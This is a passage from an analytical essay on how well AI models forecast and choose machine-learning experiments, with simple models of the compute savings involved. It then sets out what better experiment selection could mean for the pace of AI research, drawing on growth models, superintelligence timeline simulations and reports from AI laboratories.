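Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested how well models forecast the results of such experiments. They took 1,173 experiments that models and experts had proposed during 120 attempts at four of the tasks. For each one, the forecaster read the task, the experiment's description, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, then predicted the validation score.

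Different tasks use different scoring scales, so the team divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. An error of 1 is therefore as large as a typical change. The team capped errors at 2 so that a few very bad forecasts could not dominate the average.

Two simple rules serve as baselines: predicting that the new score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. To estimate the noise floor, the team repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. By this estimate, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211. The true floor is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the variation that arises when the Coder turns the same description into slightly different programs.

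The models' error is about 0.41. They have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, or about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the two rules. If the scores in an attempt had typically been changing by 0.02, the models' forecasts would be off by about 0.008 on average, compared with 0.012 for the last-score rule and 0.004 for a perfect forecaster. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, assuming that progress since GPT-4 Turbo continues along a smooth curve.

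TasteVal shows that the best model chooses and interprets experiments better than experts do. It doesn't show that the model forecasts experiments' scores better, because no experts took the forecasting test.

### Choosing well with imperfect forecasts

A model with half of the avoidable error still in its forecasts can beat experts at choosing experiments because, as the trials above suggest, experts' own forecasts are poor.

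Modest differences in accuracy also matter when there are many candidates. Suppose two researchers each pick one of ten candidates whose gains are normally distributed. The best of the ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If one researcher's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the real gains and the other's have a correlation of 0.35, their picks will average about 1.1 and 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. The first researcher therefore makes about twice as much progress per run, even though neither forecasts very well. Bansal and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first delivers about 70% of the best idea's gain.

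Mistakes also do little harm in this setting. A Researcher keeps its best solution, so a failed experiment uses only chip time, and its result helps the Researcher choose the next experiment. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, which leaves room for many wrong predictions.

The forecasting test may also understate the models' ability. It uses 1,173 experiments that somebody thought worth running, and experiments are most worth running when their results are hard to predict. A good researcher would have skipped many experiments with obvious results, so the test is missing those easy cases.

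Some evidence links making predictions to better choices. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, along with the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary Opus 5.0, but the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. Even if the improvement is real, it could be due to the wider reading rather than the predictions.

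### Where the experts still did better

Models were worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. This probably hurt its results less than it would elsewhere, because TasteVal's designers chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. In noisier work, such as reinforcement learning, it could lead a researcher to build on a series of apparent improvements that were only noise.

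Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. As a result, it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Experts cancelled 5.4 experiments per attempt and Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6, mostly because of bugs.

None of the models invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions from 18 models, with web access to search for earlier work. Some submissions tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed the structure of a component. A submission counted as invented only if it had at least one structural part that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions met this standard, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

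But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Combining known methods may be the best strategy with 40 hours on one chip. The result therefore shows that a model can reach a multiplier of 2.3 without inventing anything, but not that models are less inventive than experts. It also doesn't show how either would do on a problem that known methods can't solve.

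Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on versions of four of the tasks that hid the scoring rule, the validation data and the validation scores. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower multipliers still compare the models with experts who knew the scoring rule, and those experts might also have done worse without it.

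Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Researchers at AI companies also rarely have a quick and accurate measure of what they are trying to improve. Their experiments use far more than one chip, and many run at the same time.

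## How many experiments a forecast saves for each real advance

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the best experts' chip time, but that figure reflects designing and interpreting experiments as well as forecasting them. Two simple models can be used to estimate the saving from forecasting alone. In one, the researcher uses forecasts as a filter and runs every candidate that passes. In the other, the researcher ranks the candidates by forecast and runs only the top one.

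### Filtering out the ideas that look bad

Suppose a share p of candidates work. A researcher who runs everything needs 1/p runs per success on average. Now suppose a forecaster passes a share s of the candidates that work and a share f of those that don't. The researcher runs a share ps + (1 − p)f of all candidates, and a share ps of all candidates are successes, so

runs per success = (ps + (1 − p)f)/(ps).

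The table uses s = 0.77 and f = 0.23.

| Share of candidates that work | Runs per success, no filter | Runs per success, with filter | Saving | Candidates needed per success, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 times | 13 |
| 2.9% (1 in 35) | 35 | 11 | 3.1 times | 45 |
| 1% | 100 | 31 | 3.3 times | 130 |

The saving grows as successes get rarer, but it cannot exceed s/f, which is 3.3 here. When almost every candidate fails, this filter removes about 77% of all runs but also loses 23% of the successes.

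The 1-in-35 row matches the success rate of Karpathy's agent. With this filter, the agent would have run about 172 of its 700 experiments and found about 15 of its 20 improvements. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much each run costs and whether the agent could replace the five lost improvements by proposing more experiments.

Forecasting also has a cost. If a forecast costs c and a run costs C, the filter reduces the total cost per success whenever

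c < (1 − p)(s − f)C.

With the numbers above, when successes are rare, a forecast is worth buying if it costs less than about half as much as a run. At the prices Wang and colleagues report, a forecast costs about 40 cents and a median run costs $127. If 1% of candidates work, the filter needs 130 forecasts per success, which cost about $50, and saves 69 runs, which would have cost about $8,800. The same threshold applies to pilot runs, which cost far more than a forecast but can still cost much less than half as much as a full run.

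A filter saves a much smaller share of runs when most of the proposed ideas would succeed anyway. Bansal and colleagues found that 88% of the ideas Fable 5.1 proposed as improvements succeeded, compared with 52% for Kimi K3. At those rates, the filter above would reduce runs per success by only 8% for Fable 5.1 and by about a third for Kimi K3.

A filter therefore saves fewer experiments when the proposer has been trained on forecasts. In tests by Lin and colleagues on ordinary language models, 70.4% of the proposer's ideas did harm before training and 39.2% did afterward. If all the other ideas helped, the filter would cut the number of experiments needed for each advance by a factor of 2.0 before training and 1.4 after.

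These success rates include any positive gain. If only large improvements count as successes, p is much smaller and the filter is more useful, as long as the forecaster can recognise them.

### Pairwise accuracy is not a pass rate

The rates s and f measure how often the forecaster accepts single ideas, and they depend on how strict the researcher decides to be. A pairwise accuracy of 77%, like the one Wen and colleagues report, therefore does not mean that s is 77% and f is 23%.

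Suppose the forecaster gives each idea a score, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the good idea gets the higher score in 77% of pairs that contain one of each, the average scores of good and bad ideas are 1.04 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between these averages passes 70% of good ideas (s = 0.70) and 30% of bad ones (f = 0.30), so the maximum saving is a factor of 2.3. With s = 0.77 and f = 0.23 the maximum would be 3.3, but to reach those rates the forecaster would have to be right on about 85% of such pairs.

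A stricter threshold saves more runs. The same forecaster could pass 20% of good ideas and only 3% of bad ones. If 1% of ideas work, that means about 16 runs per success, but the proposer has to supply 500 candidates instead of the 100 needed without a forecast, and 80% of the good ones never run. This trade is worthwhile when good ideas are interchangeable and proposals are easy to generate.

Few studies report s and f directly, but Zhao and colleagues come close. They tested whether a monitor can spot a training run that is going to fail, using 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. They allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, so s was 0.80. Excluding a rule based on the same signal that defined many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, so f was 0.59 and the limit s/f was only 1.4. That monitor was a statistical model fitted to features of the training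 curves. Language models that also read the description and code caught 36%.

### What one well-chosen run is worth

The ranking model rests on the same assumption as the √R² rule, that predicted and actual gains are jointly normal with correlation r. The highest of N predictions is on average e(N) standard deviations above the mean, where e(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values. The top-ranked candidate's expected advantage over an average one is therefore

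r · e(N) standard deviations.

Since e(16) is 1.77, with r = 0.7, roughly the value for Opus 5.5 in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the top-ranked of 16 candidates is 1.24 standard deviations better than average. A researcher choosing at random would need to run about six candidates for the best of them to be this good, since e(5) is 1.16 and e(6) is 1.27. With an R² of 0.40, the rough estimate given earlier for ideas that were meant to help, the researcher would need to run between four and five.

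Ranking more candidates increases the value of the chosen run, but slowly, because e(N) can't exceed √(2 ln N), which barely rises when N is large. With r = 0.7, the top-ranked of 100 candidates is worth about 16 random runs, and the top-ranked of 1,000 is worth about 50.

Many papers report pairwise accuracy, which can be converted to r. Take two candidates and subtract one's actual gain from the other's, then do the same with their predicted gains. The two differences also have correlation r, and the forecaster is right when they have the same sign. For jointly normal values, this happens with probability

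1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Random runs that match the top-ranked of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.31 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 13 |

Lee and colleagues use this conversion to compare ForeCritic with a language model acting as judge. ForeCritic's accuracy of 79.4% gives r = 0.80, and the judge's 61.5% gives r = 0.35. Since e(8) is 1.42, choosing from eight candidates with ForeCritic gains 0.80 × 1.42 = 1.14 standard deviations. To match that gain with r = 0.35, the judge needs e(N) = 3.21, which takes at least 907 candidates.

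This figure depends heavily on ForeCritic's accuracy. On programs it had never seen, ForeCritic was right on 71.5% of pairs, which gives r = 0.62. At that accuracy, the weaker judge would need only about 100 candidates to match ForeCritic. The estimate of about 100 is the better guide because new candidates are also programs the forecaster has not seen.

Lee and colleagues caution that the model is idealised, since normal distributions lack the upper limit that real scores have. Leaving out near-ties, as many benchmarks do, raises the r calculated from the accuracy.

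A knockout tournament often eliminates the best candidate. Among 16 candidates, the best has to win four matches. If it wins each with probability 0.68, close to the accuracies Foster and colleagues measured for models that only read, it wins the tournament 21% of the time. That is more than three times the rate for random choice, and when the best candidate loses, the winner is usually still a good one.

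### What the reported savings count

The published savings range from about a third to more than a hundredfold. They count different things and use different baselines.

| Source | What they counted | Baseline | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foster and colleagues | Hours on one chip to reach the same score | Random choice among 15 programs | 1.6 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Time to reach peak performance | AIDE, which runs every program it writes | About 6 times |
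| Lee and colleagues | Time to finish a task | The same agents with their original way of choosing | 4.4–7.5 times |
| Ko and colleagues | Hours of real runs in a 12-hour search | The same search without skipping confident predictions | 30–40% |
| Wang and colleagues | Regret from running 3 of 16 candidates | The same forecaster without records | 52–58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Best gain found in 24 runs | The same forecaster without starting records | 12–16% higher gain |
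| Zhao and colleagues | Training compute for a set of related runs | Continuing the runs that lead after the first 20% | 34–43% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Chip time to reach the same score | Best expert on each task | 2.3 times |
| Yang and colleagues | GPU-hours to train a proposer | Training on real runs only | 3.4 times |
| Lin and colleagues | Real runs to train a proposer | A real run for every proposal, which nobody carried out | About 125 times |

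Much of the difference between the reported savings comes from the choice of baseline. AIDE normally runs every program, so any forecaster that lets it skip runs saves time, as Jev did despite choosing badly. Foster and colleagues' baseline already runs only one program per step, so their figure measures the benefit of choosing well and is the better guide to what forecasting adds.

The measured saving of 1.6 times is smaller than the ranking model predicts. A pairwise accuracy of 65–67% implies a correlation of about 0.5 between forecasts and results, so the top-ranked of 15 candidates should do about as well as the best of three random runs. That accuracy was measured on other tasks, with stronger models and without near-ties, so the forecaster in the real search may have been less accurate. A 24-hour search also includes steps that only fix bugs. The ranking model covers a single choice,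 whereas a search is a series of choices in which each improvement can make the next one harder.

Regret and gain don't translate directly into runs. The best of many random draws improves slowly as draws are added, so a best gain that is 15.8% higher can correspond to many more runs. If gains are normally distributed and measured from the average candidate, raising the expected best of 24 random draws by 15.8% takes about 50 draws in total. By that rough conversion, Wang and colleagues' records from the same setting were worth as much as doubling the number of runs.

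Zhao and colleagues' figure comes from stopping runs early. They replayed ten sets of pretraining runs from two open projects. Every run in a set of n trains for 20% of its planned length, and the forecaster then chooses m of them to continue, so the total is 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the compute needed to finish them all. The saving cannot exceed 80%, because every run trains for the first 20%. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose just one run per set to continue, the gap between that run's final result and the set's best was, on average, within 1% of the gap between the set's best and worst. This used about two-thirds less compute than finishing every run. To get equally close by continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark, they had to continue a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, the forecasts did no better than continuing the runs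 that were ahead.

A more accurate forecaster doesn't always save more compute. Across the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between forecasting skill and compute saved was only 0.23. A forecast that is too high by the same amount for every run in a set has a large error but still ranks the runs correctly.

Most of these figures also leave out the compute used to build the forecaster. Training ForeCritic took 33 GPU-hours on A800 chips. It saves AIDE about 41 minutes per task, so if each task occupies one chip, the savings match the training time after about 50 tasks. Training MLE-World took 43 hours on eight H200 chips. Compared with plain AIDE, it saves between 3.7 and 5.2 hours of real runs per search, so the savings match the GPU time used for training after 70 to 90 searches. Neither calculation includes the runs that produced the training data, about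 half a million for MLE-World.

### Why the remaining runs are the uncertain ones

Fewer runs per success is not the only measure of a good choice, because a researcher also runs experiments to learn something. Suppose a change has probability q of helping, with a benefit G if the researcher adopts it, and otherwise does harm L. Without a run, the researcher adopts the change only if it looks worthwhile on average, which gives an expected value of qG − (1 − q)L or zero, whichever is larger. With a run that settles the question, the researcher adopts it only if it helps, which gives qG. The difference is the value of the information from the run:

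value of the run = min(qG, (1 − q)L).

If G and L are both 1, a run is worth 0.5 when q is 50% and 0.05 when q is 5% or 95%. When q is 0% or 100%, the run is worth nothing because the researcher already knows what to do. Jaffe and Sherburn make this point about research taste, writing that a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and use the compute on one whose result is uncertain.

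Suppose a forecaster gives 80 of 100 ideas a 5% chance of working and the other 20 a 50% chance. If these probabilities are right and G and L still equal 1, running all 100 ideas produces 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5 = 14 successes on average, for a value of 14. Running only the 20 uncertain ideas produces 10 successes on average, for a value of 10, which is about 70% of the value from a fifth of the runs.

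Applying the same forecaster again saves no more experiments, because it gives each of the remaining 20 ideas the same 50% chance. Narrowing the list further requires new evidence, such as a pilot run or more records. A laboratory that uses forecasts well should therefore expect its experiments to become harder to predict, and the forecaster to look less accurate on them than on an unfiltered list.

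The formula also shows when an unlikely idea is worth testing. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of working, with a benefit of 20 if it works and a harm of 1 if it fails. Testing it is worth min(1, 0.95) = 0.95, nearly twice as much as testing an idea with even odds and a benefit of 1. A forecaster that predicts only whether an idea will work would rank the unlikely idea far below the other.

Ko and colleagues built a simple version of this reasoning into one of their search rules. The agent runs the candidate with the highest value of

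v + βu,

where v is the predicted gain, u is the forecaster's uncertainty and β sets how much uncertainty counts. A promising program with an unreliable forecast can then beat one with a slightly better and more confident forecast.

In a test that changed only β, in the steps that improve a working program, the agent's programs beat 45.4% of leaderboard entries on average with the bonus and 38.6% without it. But in the main experiment, the bonus made no clear difference.

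The results may be mixed partly because u measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. It is the probability that the program ends differently than predicted, for instance by crashing. A program can be almost certain to finish and still have a very uncertain score.

### Surprising ideas

The filter model uses a single pass rate for all good ideas, but a forecaster trained on past research probably recognises conventional good ideas more easily than surprising ones. Suppose nine of every ten good ideas are conventional, and the filter passes 83% of them. The tenth is surprising and looks like a bad idea, so it passes at the bad-idea rate of 23%. The average pass rate for good ideas is still 77%, so every figure in the first table stays the same.

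However, the filter removes surprising ideas that work at the same rate as bad ideas, so the number of runs per surprising success hardly changes, and 77% of these ideas are never tested. If they account for most of the progress in a field, the filter could cut the runs per success by a factor of three and still slow the field down. Average accuracy can't rule this out, because surprising ideas are too rare to affect it much.

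How often this happens is unknown. Studies of forecasting mostly use published methods or candidates that language models wrote, and both probably include few radical ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions among the model and expert submissions they classified, so TasteVal can't show whether a forecaster would recognise one.

The clearest advances from forecast-guided search also combined known methods. Foster and colleagues report new best results on two of their 20 tasks. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the agent with pilot runs reached 94.1%, compared with 90.4% for the previous best agent. It fine-tuned an existing model on examples with the answer options shuffled, then averaged the predictions over several orderings of the options. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the agent that only reads sampled ten chains of reasoning and took a majority vote.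 It reached 95.7%, compared with 94.2% for the best human-designed method.

A researcher can give surprising ideas a chance by setting aside some runs for candidates chosen at random. If a tenth of the runs are random, the filter chooses the rest, and 1% of all candidates work, the average number of runs per success rises from 31 to about 33. The random runs also let the researcher estimate how many good ideas the filter is rejecting.

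### Checking the winners

A forecast can reduce the number of exploratory runs, but it can't replace the repeated runs that confirm an improvement. Suppose the reference runs are already done and each apparent improvement needs 16 more runs, the number *What Broke & Why* gives for detecting a 5-point gain. Suppose also that a useless idea looks like an improvement 5% of the time by chance, and that a real improvement always looks like one.

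If 10% of ideas work, a confirmed success takes 33 runs without the filter and 22 with it. The saving falls from a factor of 2.7 to 1.5, because most of the remaining runs are confirmation. If 1% work, a confirmed success takes 195 runs without the filter and 70 with it, so the saving falls only from a factor of 3.3 to 2.8. The filter saves more here because it also removes most of the useless ideas that would have won by luck, reducing false winners from about five for every real one to about 1.5.

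The studies in the table of savings measure hours, regret or benchmark scores, and none of them counts confirmed advances in this way. Wang and colleagues say that better predictions alone do not guarantee more effective research, and that a proper test would measure research progress against total costs, including data collection.

### From small experiments to large ones

Most of the experiments behind these forecasts used small models or a single chip. An AI company wants to know what will improve a model thousands of times larger, and perhaps nobody has measured that gain.

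Suppose a forecast has a correlation r₁ with the gain at small scale, and the small-scale gain has a correlation r₂ with the large-scale gain. If the forecast contains no other information about the large model, its correlation with the large-scale gain is r₁r₂. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models correctly predicted the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to an r₂ of about 0.81. With r₁ = 0.7, the product is 0.57. Using the forecast to choose one large run from 16 candidates is then worth about four random large runs, compared with six if the correlation were still 0.7 at large scale. Their small models had 150 million parameters, only about a sevenfold increase to the large model, and r₂ could be much lower for a larger increase.

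Drug discovery shows what can happen when a cheap test predicts the final result poorly. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for finding candidates improved enormously. They use a model of screening, much like the ranking model above, to explain how this could happen. The most important factor in the model is predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's laboratory result and its effect in patients. When good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

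The ranking model leads to a similar result. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates gives an expected gain of 1.94 standard deviations when r = 0.6, but matching that gain takes about 12,000 candidates when r = 0.5. An AI laboratory that generated ten times as many ideas would therefore gain nothing if its forecasts and small experiments became slightly worse at predicting what works in its largest models.

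Machine learning researchers can check their forecasts sooner than drug developers can, because a large training run takes weeks or months and a clinical trial takes years. They can add the result to the forecaster's records as soon as the run ends. But large runs are also the most expensive to repeat, so the records will contain few results at the scale where forecasts matter most.

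## What this would mean for the pace of AI research

AI systems that could do all the thinking and coding in AI research would still need chips to run their experiments. Economists and forecasters disagree about how much that would slow them down. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined whether AI could keep improving AI software, and so its own capabilities, on a fixed stock of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the main obstacle, limited computing power, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). If every idea has to be tested by running an experiment, adding more AI researchers may only lengthen the queue for chips.

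### How well labour can replace chips

L is the amount of research labour, human and artificial, and E is the compute for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. The table shows the speed of progress under three possible rules. Under each rule, doubling both L and E doubles the speed.

| Change | min(L, E) | 2/(1/L + 1/E) | √(LE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the labour | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
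| 100 times the labour | 1 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 100 times the labour, 2.3 times the compute | 2.3 | 4.5 | 15 |

In the left column, extra labour doesn't speed up research without extra compute. In the middle column, it can at most double the speed, and in the right column there is no limit to the speedup it can produce.

Better selection of experiments counts as a larger E in these formulas. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste so that doubling it has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. The last row uses their multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Once labour is plentiful, this multiplier speeds up progress by a factor of 2.3 in the left and middle columns, but only 1.5 in the right one. Good selection therefore helps most if the people who expect a compute bottleneck are right.

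It is hard to tell from past data which column is closest to the truth. Doubling the labour gives 1.33 under one rule and 1.41 under another, a difference that would be hard to detect, but when labour grows a hundredfold the two results differ by a factor of five. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute from changes in their relative prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls those findings inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they do, a laboratory needs more compute every year just to run the same number of useful experiments.

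Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Each side's case

Experiments use most of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. They also give reasons why compute could become scarcer. Revenue may grow too slowly to pay for ever more chips, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

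Selecting experiments well is also valuable because experiments use 90% of research compute. If selection reduced the compute a laboratory needed for experiments by a multiplier of 2.3, and final training needed as much as before, the laboratory could make the same progress with about half its research compute (0.1 + 0.9/2.3). The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a multiplier of 2.3 equals about eight months of that growth. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the best models' multiplier has recently doubled every three months, while the chip stock doubles every seven.

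Jaffe and Sherburn also argue that AI researchers could raise their multiplier by thinking more, for instance by analysing finished experiments and predicting the results of new ones. This thinking also uses compute, but a forecast takes far less than a typical run. Someone who expects a bottleneck can answer that the multiplier comes from small experiments with quick, clear results and may not keep rising.

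### TasteVal's trend in the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn express the trend per unit of general capability instead of per month so that they can put it into growth models. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points of ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before.

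They first put this figure into the AI Futures Model, which a team including Daniel Kokotajlo built to forecast when AI will far surpass human abilities. In the model, the pace after AI has fully automated coding depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the speed of AI research takes less time than the last. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within five years. If each instead takes 120% as long as the one before, the fifth doubling alone takes more than two years.

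Kokotajlo's own settings, from August 2026, have taste doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that with 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | About 8 points per doubling | 4.6 points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

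Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on TasteVal, and that the recent rate continues for as long as the model runs. The multiplier has doubled only about three times since GPT-5.2. They also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve at the same rate. They take every other setting from Kokotajlo.

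TasteVal gives a reason to expect faster progress than Kokotajlo assumed, but it doesn't rule out his original figure of 8 points, which falls within the new figure's 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points. Even with his original figure, about half the simulations produce the singularity, so the outcome also depends heavily on the rest of the model.

### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in human labour or compute. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less compute to reach the same performance. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700.

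Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research that finds better algorithms. Working against this loop, improvements become harder to find as the easier ones run out. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as efficiency grows) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They set the last term to 6.5, the number of points ECI rises when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). This assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

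Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points of ECI. Each doubling makes the next one harder, and with a return of 1, keeping the same pace takes twice the research effort. The loop therefore accelerates only if gaining those 4.5 points more than doubles research effort.

Recent progress falls short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect per point to grow as models improve.

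The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress covers only pretraining, and another estimate puts progress across the whole process of building a model at 10-fold a year. With 10-fold progress and unchanged growth in effort, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be 0.073, which is below 0.09.

### Adding taste to the loop

In this model, more capable AI speeds up research only by making each AI researcher more productive. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work, and Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second effect. If the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, effective compute for experiments grows by ln 2/4.6 = 0.151 per point. This almost equals the threshold, because doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about as many points as it takes to double taste.

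Each effect counts in proportion to its share of research spending, so research effort grows per ECI point by

γS_K + 0.151S_E.

S_K is the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, and S_E is the share that goes to experiments that AI directs. The return to researcher quality, γ, measures how much more research the same spending on AI researchers produces when they become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, but they found no public data on S_K.

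Jaffe and Sherburn assume a fully automated laboratory in which AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, so the two shares add up to 1. If the shares are equal, the total exceeds 0.154 when γ is above 0.157. If experiments take 95% of spending, γ has to be above about 0.21, and most of its estimated range is still above that.

Now suppose that a third of the money goes to people. If the rest all goes to AI researchers, γ has to exceed 0.23. Once experiments take more than about 30% of total spending, even a γ of 0.3 isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so the share assumed here is not extreme. This result depends largely on full automation.

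The result is also uncertain because TasteVal's interval is wide. If the multiplier doubles every 8.8 points, taste adds only 0.079 per point, and with an even split γ has to exceed 0.23. If it doubles every 3.1 points, every value in the range of γ is high enough. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste, because otherwise adding taste would count the same improvement twice.

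### What the laboratories report

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents wrote. That share is weak evidence of how much planning matters, since a decision about which experiment to run can take a few sentences while the code takes thousands of lines. Someone also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

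OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

That month, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing time for Astra fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, which suggests that compute is scarce. A laboratory that skips experiments because it can forecast their results would probably use the freed computing time for other experiments. Better selection of experiments would then speed up research without lowering the compute bill.

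Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared human researchers with Claude at making AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's report describes AI that designs its own successor as possible "given enough compute". In its most extreme scenario, as The Decoder describes it, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. Such figures could help supply the missing spending shares in the growth model.

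Laboratories could also limit the pace themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would apply whether a laboratory lowered the loss with more chips or with better-chosen experiments, but it would not cover improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

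The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining the company in 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But training compute is not the same as compute for experiments, so the finding doesn't show that a shortage of experiments would be harmless. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic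 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### From one chip to a frontier training run

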